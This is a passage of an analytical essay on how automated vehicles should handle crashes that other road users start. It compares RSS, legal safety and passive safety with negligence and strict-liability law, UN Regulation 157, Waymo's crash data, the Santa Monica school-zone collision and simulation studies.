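One real case Koopman and Widen discuss is a 2023 crash in San Francisco, in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her too. It stopped, lost track of where she was, and then pulled over, dragging her underneath. Koopman and Widen say the robotaxi could arguably have driven more defensively and perhaps avoided hitting her, but they consider the decision to move again a serious failure in any case. They write that blaming the other driver for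 starting the crash is easy but unlikely to prevent the next one.

In an earlier paper, *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), the two proposed applying negligence law to the software one crash at a time. An automated vehicle would be negligent if an attentive and unimpaired human driver would have created less risk of harm in the same situation. A good average safety record over millions of miles would not excuse it.

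### What a court would ask

*Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on programming British road rules, lists the four elements of a negligence claim as harm, a duty of care towards the victim, a breach of that duty, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. A victim's own mistake does not cancel any of these, so two people can be negligent in the same crash. In Britain, drivers owe pedestrians more care than pedestrians owe them, and must anticipate behaviour that makes an accident more likely. The duty to drive with due care also includes braking when necessary to prevent a collision (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021, *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*).

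English courts once refused compensation to anyone who had contributed to their own injury. Davies v Mann (1842) created an exception. A man had left his donkey on a public road with its front feet tied together, and a wagon ran it over. The owner won because the wagon driver could have avoided the donkey by taking ordinary care. American courts developed this into the last-clear-chance doctrine, under which a negligent victim can still recover damages if the other party had the final opportunity to prevent the accident. The fifth rule of RSS is similar, but under it the car shares the responsibility instead of bearing all of it.

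Most American states have since adopted comparative negligence, which divides the damages according to fault. Suppose a pedestrian crosses against a red light, a robotaxi that could have stopped hits them, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to the pedestrian and 30% to the robotaxi's operator. If the damages are $1 million, the operator pays $300,000 in California. In Texas it pays nothing, because a victim who bears more than half the fault cannot recover damages.

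Several European countries make the owner or keeper of a motor vehicle liable to pedestrians without proof of negligence. The German Road Traffic Act makes an exception for force majeure, an extraordinary outside event such as a natural disaster. France's Badinter law of 5 July 1985 does not allow even that defence. In the Netherlands, as Prakken explains in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, an owner can escape liability if a pedestrian's or cyclist's mistake was too improbable to take into account. Dutch courts do not consider it improbable that someone will suddenly cross the road, cycle without lights or fail to give way.

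The table below shows how these laws apply when an automated car obeys every traffic rule but hits someone who carelessly ran into the road.

| Law | If the person is an adult | If the person is nine years old |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Owner liable, though the court may divide the damages | Owner liable unless the child was reckless almost to the point of intent |
| Germany | Keeper liable, but the adult's fault reduces the damages | Keeper liable, with no reduction for the child's carelessness |
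| France | Full compensation for injury, unless the adult's inexcusable fault was the only cause | Full compensation for injury, unless the child sought it |
| California | Operator liable only if negligent, and the adult's fault reduces the damages | Same rule, but the court judges the child by what is reasonable at that age |

A car can therefore satisfy legal safety while its owner or operator still has to pay. In the first three rows, having to pay does not show that the car drove badly. Strict liability lets injured people claim from whoever chose to put a dangerous machine on the road, and it would apply even if no driver could have prevented the crash. Prakken argues that strict liability still affects how a car should drive, because an owner who wants to avoid paying has to accept almost any reasonable sacrifice to avoid collisions.

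Other parts of the law do concern how well somebody drove. When two motor vehicles collide, Dutch courts release only a "perfect driver" from all liability, and German courts similarly ask what an ideal driver would have done. RSS holds nobody responsible when a car swerves around a stationary one and the car behind then hits the stationary car. But a Dutch or German court would probably hold the owner of the car that hit it at least partly liable, since a perfect driver would have kept a longer distance.

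German courts also have a rule that closely resembles legal safety. Under the principle of trust, drivers may generally rely on others to obey the traffic rules until they see signs to the contrary, but the principle does not apply to children. The German road traffic regulations require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake so that they do not endanger children, elderly people or people who need help. Under California's standard jury instructions, adults must likewise anticipate the ordinary behaviour of children. In the Munich researchers' terms, the law drops the behavioural assumption for a child before the child has done anything wrong, as Pek did by hand for the pedestrian looking at his phone.

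A manufacturer may be liable even if it does what the rest of the industry does. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper that applies American law to the Cruise crash, cites the 1932 case of the tugboat T. J. Hooper, in which a court held that an entire industry's failure to adopt available safety equipment did not excuse a company for lacking it. The paper argues that Cruise should have programmed its cars to stay put after hitting someone, as Waymo and Mobileye had said theirs would, and that it breached its duty by not doing so. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles because of the pull-over manoeuvre.

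### What regulators require

Regulators have moved in the same direction as the courts. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, forbids the system to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It also requires the system to avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely without causing another one, a duty very close to the fifth rule of RSS. Approval under the regulation depends on this duty, whereas the guarantee of RSS does not depend on the fifth rule.

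The regulation also requires the system to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has just cut in. A designer therefore cannot shorten the following distance by assuming, as RSS allows, that the driver ahead will brake less hard than the car can.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 applies to fully automated vehicles, including driverless robotaxis. They must detect the risk of a collision with other road users or with sudden obstacles such as lost cargo, and brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions. They must also consider how vulnerable the people involved are. Neither regulation limits foreseeable events to lawful ones.

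Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel both "safely" and "legally", which the Act defines separately. A vehicle travels legally if the risk that it will commit a traffic offence is acceptably low, and safely if it meets an acceptably safe standard. Ministers must describe that standard in a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The government asked for evidence on these principles in 2025 and planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

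The UN forum responsible for Regulation 157 has also drafted a regulation on automated driving systems that is not limited to lane keeping, and scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. Under the draft, approval depends largely on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues, with evidence, that the system is safe. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is at an earlier stage. In July 2026, it announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the country's first performance standards for automated vehicles, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

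### Turning a competent driver into a test

"Careful and competent" is too vague to test against, so the guidance in Regulation 157 replaces the phrase with a simulated driver. This driver notices a vehicle cutting in from the next lane once that vehicle has moved 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to a maximum of 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. Any crash this driver would avoid counts as preventable, and the automated system has to avoid it too.

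Suppose the car is closing on the other vehicle at 10 metres per second. In the 1.15 seconds before the simulated driver brakes, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres. It shrinks by another 5.5 metres while the braking builds up and 3.9 metres while the driver loses the remaining excess speed. The crash is therefore preventable if the gap is at least 21 metres when the driver first notices the movement.

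The regulation itself sets a simpler condition for the moment when the other vehicle enters the lane. The system must avoid the collision if the time to impact at the current speeds is longer than

*v*ᵣ/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v*ᵣ is the difference in speed in metres per second. The other vehicle must keep a steady speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At a difference of 10 metres per second, the time is about 1.18 seconds and the gap 11.8 metres.

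Regulation 157 can require more than legal safety does. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h and a vehicle travelling at 24 km/h merges 15 metres in front of it. With the braking and reaction time used earlier for the Munich safety layer, the car would need a gap of 19.6 metres. The merging driver has broken the rules by leaving too little room, so a collision would not breach legal safety. The regulation still requires the system to avoid it.

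Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses its own simulated driver as a safety benchmark, called NIEON for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict" (Waymo, 2022). NIEON represents someone who is never drunk, tired or distracted and is always looking at the danger. Waymo uses it to estimate when such a person would react to a developing conflict, and compares the result with what its software does in a simulation of the same events. The benchmark is demanding in one respect, since no real driver is always attentive.

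But both models respond only once a conflict is visible. Regulation 157's driver responds when a vehicle leaves the centre of its lane, and NIEON responds when somebody appears. Neither tests whether a careful driver would already have slowed down because of what might happen next. Waymo's own results suggest that this kind of anticipation matters. In an earlier study, its software prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without an urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let another vehicle turn.

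In June 2026 Waymo introduced the Reference Driver, a successor to NIEON that it developed with Delft University of Technology. According to Waymo (2026), the model continually updates its predictions of what others will do and selects braking, swerving or both. It can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can test how much the results depend on the model's assumptions.

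### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board published its preliminary findings in March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queueing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle and hurried across the road, passing between it and the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked, but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

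Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) notes that this figure came from the older type of model.

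Koopman thinks this is the wrong comparison. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (Koopman, 2026), he argues that the benchmark should be a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the surroundings. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and parents were dropping off their children. A driver should expect that a child might run out from between vehicles on a school morning like that. Koopman also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

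Waymo's own figures partly support him. Under constant braking, a car's squared speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its initial speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph, the squared speed is only 225, so a car braking just as hard from the same spot would have stopped before reaching the girl.

By the same calculation, the human driver removes 93 units by slowing from 17 mph to 14. If this driver had been travelling at 10 mph, with 100 units to lose, the impact would have been at less than 3 mph. A driver who had anticipated a child would have done better than the robotaxi did, even with slower, ordinary human reactions. These are rough estimates from rounded speeds, and they assume that the girl would have run out at the same place.

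The speed of 15 mph is relevant because, according to the NTSB, the crash happened in a 25-mph school zone about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15-mph one. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The car was well within the limit when it hit the girl, but a careful driver would hardly have considered the street much safer than two seconds earlier.

This collision would not breach legal safety as Pek specifies it, because the girl crossed in front of a moving car. RSS might have required the car to drive more slowly, depending on how fast its designers assumed a hidden child could run.

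NHTSA opened its own investigation five days after the crash to examine whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of children (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). This question is closer to Koopman's than to Waymo's. In its first summary, NHTSA said that the girl had come from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB's video evidence showed a queue of cars. This difference hardly weakens Koopman's argument, because cars queuing outside a school in the morning probably contain children who are about to get out.

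Much of the evidence is not public. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including what the girl was doing before she came into view. NHTSA asked the company how its cars recognise school zones and groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. Both investigations were still open in June 2026, and the NTSB's preliminary findings did not give a probable cause. In November, NHTSA began investigating whether a 2025 recall had stopped Waymo's cars from driving past stopped school buses. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) mentioned the Santa Monica case but reported no outcome.

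### Whether anyone can prove such a duty, and what it would cost

Defenders of the narrower standards object that nobody can prove a car will always be careful. A proof needs a precise boundary between what the car must handle and what it need not. McLachlan and colleagues describe a gap between technical rules, which are exact enough to program, and laws for drivers, which use flexible terms such as "reasonable care" to cover unforeseen situations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS around this difficulty.

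Regulation 157 shows that the objection does not apply to every duty to avoid crashes that others start. Its condition for vehicles that cut in is as exact as the RSS safe distance, and engineers could in principle prove that a car meets it. But the regulation is this exact for only a few situations on motorways, where there are no pedestrians or cyclists.

The right amount of caution on a school street is harder to specify. Prakken lists circumstances that Dutch courts expect drivers to consider, including bus stops, parked cars that block the view, busy shopping streets and unusual weather. One court remarked that cyclists in Amsterdam often ride in the dark without lights, so the right amount of caution can depend on the city. In 2017, Prakken thought that automated cars were largely unable to interpret situations in this way.

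Koopman and Widen propose turning some of this caution into constraints on behaviour. They suggest, for example, that a car should leave the travel lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the car's software calculates. A limit of 10 mph beside a queue of cars at a school would be a similar rule. Engineers could prove that a car obeys each rule, assuming it recognises the situation, but they could not prove that the list of rules is complete. Koopman and Widen accept this, and write that designers cannot reasonably assess every such risk before deployment, partly because some requirements will come from court cases that have not happened yet.

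Excessive caution is also a problem, because it slows traffic. Suppose a car has to be able to stop for a child who steps out three metres ahead. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 8 metres per second squared, it can drive at no more than about 18 km/h. If it kept to that speed beside every row of parked cars, it would need 100 seconds to cover 500 metres of city street, instead of 36 seconds at 50 km/h. Prakken recounts that Californian police stopped a Google self-driving car for holding up traffic at 24 mph in a 35-mph zone, after Google had capped its speed for safety reasons. Dutch law forbids impeding other road users as well as endangering them.

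This is a strong argument against driving slowly everywhere, but it is weak when applied to a school street at half past eight in the morning. Drop-off lasts for a short time each day, and the 15-mph zone next to the crash site shows that the authorities already accept the delay. A competent driver would not crawl past every parked car, so the standard Koopman proposes would allow normal speeds on most streets, provided the software can tell which streets need more care.

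Some defenders question the comparison with a careful driver. Riggs, who directs a research initiative on automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, pointed out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. She may well have been better off with the robotaxi than with a typical driver. But Britain's Act does not use the typical driver as its standard, and a court hearing a negligence case would not excuse a careless human just because many others are as careless.

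Hindsight is a more serious difficulty, because a lower speed would have prevented or softened almost any crash. The calculation for Santa Monica therefore does not by itself show that the car was driving too fast. A fair test must compare the car's driving with what a competent driver would have done with the information available before the girl appeared. Investigators can make that comparison for a single crash, but a manufacturer has to decide in advance, for every street its cars use, how likely a mistake by someone else must be before the car slows down for it.

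## How many crashes the exclusion covers and how many could be avoided

If crashes that other people start are rare or unavoidable, a designer can exclude them from a guarantee with little loss of safety. Defenders of legal safety and RSS should therefore expect a car that obeys the rules to have few crashes, and those few to be unavoidable. Critics expect other people's mistakes to cause most of the crashes that remain once a car stops making its own, and they think a careful car could still prevent many of them. Passive safety excludes a different group of crashes, those that happen while the car is standing still, whoever started them.

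The share of crashes that others start isn't enough to settle this dispute, because it would be 100% for a car that met legal safety perfectly, whether the car crashed once a year or a hundred times. The number of crashes per mile and the number that a better response would have prevented also matter.

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, because other American robotaxi companies publish little or nothing about their mileage. Waymo's software does not rely on others obeying the rules, and may give way even when it has priority. Its record therefore reflects cars that also try to avoid crashes that other people would cause, and a car that guarded only against lawful behaviour might do worse.

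### Who starts the crashes

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes all 47 contacts between Waymo's cars and anything else during 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a trained operator on board. Eighteen of the contacts happened on the road, and the other 29 happened in simulations of what the car would have done if the operator had not taken over. Another road user broke a rule or made some other mistake in nearly all of them, including the eight most serious, in which an airbag went off or probably would have. In 15 of the 16 rear-end contacts, another vehicle ran into the Waymo car, and in 11 of the 15 angled collisions, the other driver failed to give way.

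Both sides can use these figures. Other people's mistakes clearly caused most of the contacts, as critics would expect. But in several of the serious events the car braked hard and still crashed, which suggests that some of these crashes are difficult to avoid. A list of contacts also leaves out conflicts that ended without contact, so it cannot be used to measure how often the car avoided a collision.

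Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, have since made an independent count. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that operators must file with NHTSA and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including doubtful cases. Between July 2021 and December 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver. The researchers judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in five of these crashes, possibly the main contributor in another five, and not the main contributor in the other 54 (84%).

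Those 54 are roughly the crashes that legal safety and RSS leave out, although neither standard uses "main contributor" as its test. Passive safety leaves out the 28 crashes in which the Waymo car was standing still just before the impact. The car was moving in the other 36, and it was not the main contributor in at least 26 of those. The choice of standard therefore greatly affects which crashes count as failures.

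More recent figures from Los Angeles are similar. The L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) counted 186 crashes that Waymo had reported in the county by early October. The Waymo car had stopped in 82 of them (44%) and was driving straight ahead in another 65. More than 80% of the crashes caused no apparent injury. The article also mentions three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in other cities, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

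Judgements about who caused a crash rest on weak evidence, because the operators write the reports. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify which vehicle had struck the other from the written accounts. The recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified it that way in only seven of them. Jang concluded that the model's answers followed the operators' way of describing events. The IIHS researchers seem to have been less easily misled. They classed the automated car as the striking vehicle in 14% of police-reportable crashes, compared with about 11% by the contact points in Jang's somewhat different sample. However, they had no video to check the accounts against.

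### Rates for each type of crash

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Human drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes that injured somebody, and Waymo's cars had about 180, or 82% fewer. The reduction was 95% for crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% for crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off.

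The reductions vary widely by type of crash. These are the company's figures for crashes with injuries:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
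| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, had similar results. Waymo reports that the study showed 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

The table does not show who started each crash, so the following estimate is rough. In most two-vehicle crashes, one driver creates the danger and the other fails to avoid it, so the average driver is in each role about half the time. A car that never started a crash, but was no better than average at avoiding crashes started by others, would therefore have about half the expected number.

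For rear-end crashes, half the expected number is between 84 and 85, and Waymo had 88. This is consistent with Waymo's cars rarely hitting others but being hit as often as any other car. At intersections, half the expected number is 202, and Waymo had 15. Even if other drivers started all 15, Waymo's cars avoided more than 90% of the crashes that human drivers in the same position would have had. The calculation assumes that other drivers make mistakes as often around Waymo's cars as around other cars, which nobody has measured.

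The IIHS figures give a much weaker result. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers (1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles against 4.06), and that its rate of angle crashes, including side impacts, was 61% lower. By the same calculation, the cars avoided only about a fifth of the crashes that others started, and the margin of error includes zero. The IIHS count ends in 2024 and includes crashes that caused only damage, whereas Waymo's table covers injury crashes up to 2026. Waymo also raises the human figure to allow for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, but without this correction its figures would still show that the cars avoided almost nine in ten. The size of the benefit at intersections remains uncertain.

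Results also varied by city in the IIHS study. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often per mile than human drivers did. In San Francisco the reduction was only 35%, and in Austin Waymo did 3% worse than the human drivers, although the Austin figure was based on just two crashes.

Empty cars make the injury figures look better because fewer people are at risk in each crash. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study, and *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. Jang estimates that having fewer people at risk accounts for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often their crashes injure somebody. Airbags can go off in an empty car, so the 82% reduction in crashes that set off an airbag is stronger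 evidence that the cars avoid collisions than the injury figures are.

All these comparisons measure the cars against an average of all drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at a phone, rather than against the careful and competent driver described in British law.

### Why insurance claims answer a different question

Insurance studies count liability claims against the car's owner or operator instead of crashes. If a driver runs into the back of a Waymo car at a red light, the crash appears in Waymo's table, but that driver's insurer normally pays. Liability claims therefore mostly measure how often a car causes harm that its owner or operator has to pay for.

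*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general. They had 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, many of which can brake automatically.

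This is good evidence that Waymo's cars seldom cause crashes, which is close to what RSS tries to guarantee. It is weak evidence about how well they avoid crashes that other people cause, since most of those would not have led to a successful claim against Waymo. A car that did nothing to avoid red-light runners could have an almost equally good claims record. Claims are also an imperfect measure of legal responsibility. Under comparative negligence, an injured pedestrian who was mostly at fault may still have a claim, and insurers sometimes settle doubtful claims because a court case would cost more.

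### Replaying fatal crashes

A more direct way to find out how many crashes a car could avoid is to simulate it in crashes that really happened. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) began with all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's robotaxis operate in much of the city. The researchers could use 72 of the crashes and left out the others because records were missing, the road had changed, the speed limit was above 45 mph, or there was no ordinary car for the software to replace.

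An outside engineering firm reconstructed everyone's movements before each crash, without knowing who had ordered the work or why. The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. They called whoever first did something unexpected the initiator, and the other party the responder. These labels do not assign fault, but most of the initiators that the software had to respond to had run a red light, failed to give way or crossed the road without priority.

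The researchers timed each simulation so that the vehicles would collide if neither reacted. Otherwise, the software might have avoided the crash just by arriving a second earlier or later than the original driver. They assumed that the other party would do nothing to avoid the crash, and they started each run early enough for the software to drive normally before the other party came into view. They ran every simulation five times and used the worst result.

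In the initiator role, the software avoided all 52 crashes without braking hard or swerving. It stopped at red lights, stayed in its lane and waited for adequate gaps before turning. In the responder role, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes (82%).

| Crash in which the software was the responder | Number | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At an intersection | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
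| With a pedestrian | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Another vehicle hitting it from behind | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all four of the less severe crashes, the other vehicle turned left across the software's path at the last moment. The software reduced its speed at impact by 19% to 66% compared with the original driver.

The software avoided 84 crashes across both roles. A guarantee that covers only the car's own mistakes would have required it to avoid the 52 in which it was the initiator, but not the 32 (38%) in which it was the responder. In nine of the ten pedestrian crashes, the pedestrian crossed the road without priority, so hitting them would not have breached legal safety as Pek specifies it.

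A real car with one of the narrower guarantees would probably avoid some of the 32 too, since the Munich safety layer and the fifth rule of RSS both make it respond to other people's mistakes. Driving lawfully also helps, because a car that keeps to the speed limit has more time to stop when someone else makes a mistake. The 38% therefore measures what the guarantee leaves out, not how many more people would die if designers adopted it.

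### Whether an attentive person could have done the same

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used NIEON, Waymo's simulated attentive driver, to test whether Waymo's software avoided these crashes only because it reacts faster than a person. They left out the three crashes in which another vehicle hit the responder from behind. Waymo's software had avoided 20 of the other 36 without an emergency manoeuvre.

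That left 16 conflicts that called for hard braking or a swerve. Waymo's software avoided a collision in 12 of them and NIEON in 10. Compared with the original crashes, the software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. The software did better mainly because it reacted faster. In three of its six collisions, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve by the time of impact.

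Most of the conflicts therefore did not require superhuman reactions. However, NIEON took over from Waymo's software only when the conflict began, at the speed and position the software had chosen. This means the comparison cannot show whether a careful person would also have avoided the other 20 crashes, which matter most to the dispute. Scanlon and colleagues conclude that following the rules of the road is not enough to get the full safety benefit.

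### How far to trust the simulations

Waymo employees wrote both studies and ran the simulations with Waymo's software and simulator. The outside reconstructions reduce the risk of bias but do not remove it, because Waymo decided how to place its software in each crash and when a crash counted as avoided. Nobody outside Waymo has repeated the simulations.

The reconstructions rely on police files, which often do not record exact speeds or the timing of traffic lights. The researchers tried several timings when a light was about to turn amber, but otherwise simulated only one version of each crash. They acknowledge that some successes at intersections were narrow, so a slightly different speed or position could have changed the outcome in either direction. Police files also rarely mention other nearby traffic, so a simulated car may have had room to swerve or a clear view that the original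 driver did not have.

The sample is also small and unusual. With only 39 cases, sampling error alone means the true avoidance rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 91%. All the crashes were in one sunny city, and every crash with a recorded road surface was on a dry road. They were also crashes that a human responder had failed to avoid, perhaps because of drink or distraction. An alert driver might have avoided many of them, so the results do not show how much better the software is than a good driver.

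The studies also leave out crashes that automated cars might start in new ways, through a software fault or a misread scene. They are stronger evidence that a car can avoid many crashes started by others than they are for any exact percentage. Defenders predict that most of these crashes are unavoidable, but an 82% success rate would have to be far too high for that prediction to be nearly right.

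### Why other drivers hit automated cars from behind

Rear-end crashes fit the defenders' prediction much better. NHTSA's Wiacek (2026) analyzed crash reports up to June 2025 in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* and found that in 97% of rear-end crashes involving automated cars, the other vehicle hit the automated car from behind. Jang looked only at the more serious crashes of driverless cars and found that they were hit from behind roughly eight times for every time they hit another vehicle from behind. For human drivers the ratio is one to one, because every rear-end crash has one vehicle in front and one behind. Jang notes that Californian reports from 2014 to 2017 showed the same pattern.

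The harmless explanation is that automated cars keep their distance from the car in front, so they rarely hit it, but they cannot stop the car behind from hitting them. They might also brake when human drivers would not expect it. If so, their own driving would cause some of the crashes that count as others' fault under legal safety and RSS, and gentler braking would prevent those crashes.

Wiacek's figures do not rule this out. When another vehicle ran into the back of a car with no safety driver, the front car was standing still in 78% of cases and slowing down in only 9%. But a car that has just braked sharply for no good reason can also be standing still when the next driver hits it. Jang found that driverless cars were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven ones, and therefore saw no sign that unusual braking was distorting the results. This check is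 also indirect, because the reports do not include how hard the car braked or why.

Crash rates are more informative. If Waymo's cars often provoked rear-end crashes, other drivers should run into them more often per mile than into human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues found that this happened 40% less often, although the margin of error runs from 65% less to 3% more. In Waymo's injury figures, the rate is about the same as for human drivers. Odd braking is therefore unlikely to cause a large share of these crashes, but it could still cause some, especially if Waymo's cars otherwise drive in ways that make such crashes less likely.

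Sideswipes between vehicles going the same way are more concerning. Jang found that the driverless car was stationary in 65% of them, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. In Wiacek's data, 43% of the driverless cars sideswiped by other vehicles had stopped in traffic or elsewhere, and another 24% were picking up passengers. Where a driverless car stops may therefore matter more in these crashes than how it brakes.

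Other independent work is less favourable to automated cars. Abdel-Aty and Ding's 2024 study, which Jang summarises, compared 2,100 crashes from Californian and federal reports with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. Automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most conditions, but about five times as likely at dawn or dusk and twice as likely when turning. The study combined fully automated cars with ordinary cars with driver assistance, so it does not show which type accounts for the higher risks.

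### The evidence that would settle the dispute

No study has compared a car that tries to avoid crashes no matter who causes them with one that guards only against lawful behaviour by other people. Researchers could run the same reconstructed crashes with two versions of one driving program, identical except for what they assume about others. The difference in avoided crashes would be the number of additional crashes due to the exclusion. An independent body should choose the crashes, include minor ones and near misses, and vary the speeds and positions that the police files leave uncertain. Researchers could also model a careful driver who controls the car from well before the conflict, to find how many of the remaining crashes a competent person would have prevented.

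Evidence from the road should include conflicts as well as crashes. Robotaxis record what happens around them, so operators could report how often another person's mistake forced the robotaxi to brake or swerve, and how often a collision followed. Jang's work suggests that outsiders would have to check these reports against video. For rear-end crashes, a record of the robotaxi's speed and braking over the last few seconds, and of why it braked, would show whether it had surprised the driver behind.

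Teoh and colleagues also want every operator to report its mileage by month, place and type of operation. Only Waymo now does this voluntarily in any detail, so nobody can calculate crash rates for the other companies, whose cars may be much worse than Waymo's at avoiding crashes when other people make mistakes.

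## Whether stopping is safe

In 28 of the 64 Waymo crashes the insurance researchers examined, the Waymo car was standing still just before the impact. All 28 count as successes under passive safety and under not-at-fault planning, which uses the same definition. Most fallback manoeuvres also end at a standstill, but a stationary machine can still be in a dangerous place. Mitsch and colleagues warn that a robot with passive safety may "go kamikaze" by stopping where somebody else can no longer avoid hitting it.

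### Leaving others room to stop

Passive-friendly safety is meant to prevent this. The robot must stop before anyone reaches it, and far enough away that they can still stop too. Mitsch and colleagues proved that a robot achieves this if it keeps the following distance while moving:

distance > *v*²/2*b* + *Vv*/*b* + *V*²/2*b*ₒ + *τV*

The first two terms come from the condition for ordinary passive safety. The other two are the stopping distance of the person or vehicle approaching the robot. It moves at up to *V*, takes at most *τ* seconds to react and can brake at *b*ₒ or harder, so it travels up to *τV* before it starts to brake and up to *V*²/2*b*ₒ while braking. A robot that is about to accelerate needs the same extra allowance for its control cycle as before.

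The earlier robot moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Near a person moving at 2 metres per second, passive safety requires 1.25 metres. If the person needs half a second to react and can brake at the same rate as the robot, passive-friendly safety requires 3.25 metres, because the person's reaction time and braking distance each add 1 metre.

The first part of the proof shows that, whatever the robot does, it always leaves the other party room to stop. The second part shows that, once the robot has stopped, the other party has at least one way to stop without touching it. The proof therefore shows that a person can avoid the collision, but not that they will. It covers somebody who comes round a corner without looking, as long as they brake when they see the robot, but not somebody who never looks up.

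Unlike passive safety, this stronger guarantee requires assumptions about how fast others react and how well they brake. If the person in the example is reading a message and takes 1.5 seconds to react, the distance grows to 5.25 metres.

Slowing down does not help much either, because the last two terms do not depend on the robot's speed and together come to two metres. The robot could pass one metre from a closed door at 0.83 metres per second under passive safety, but could not pass at any speed under passive-friendly safety. A robot that strictly followed the passive-friendly rule could not use most corridors.

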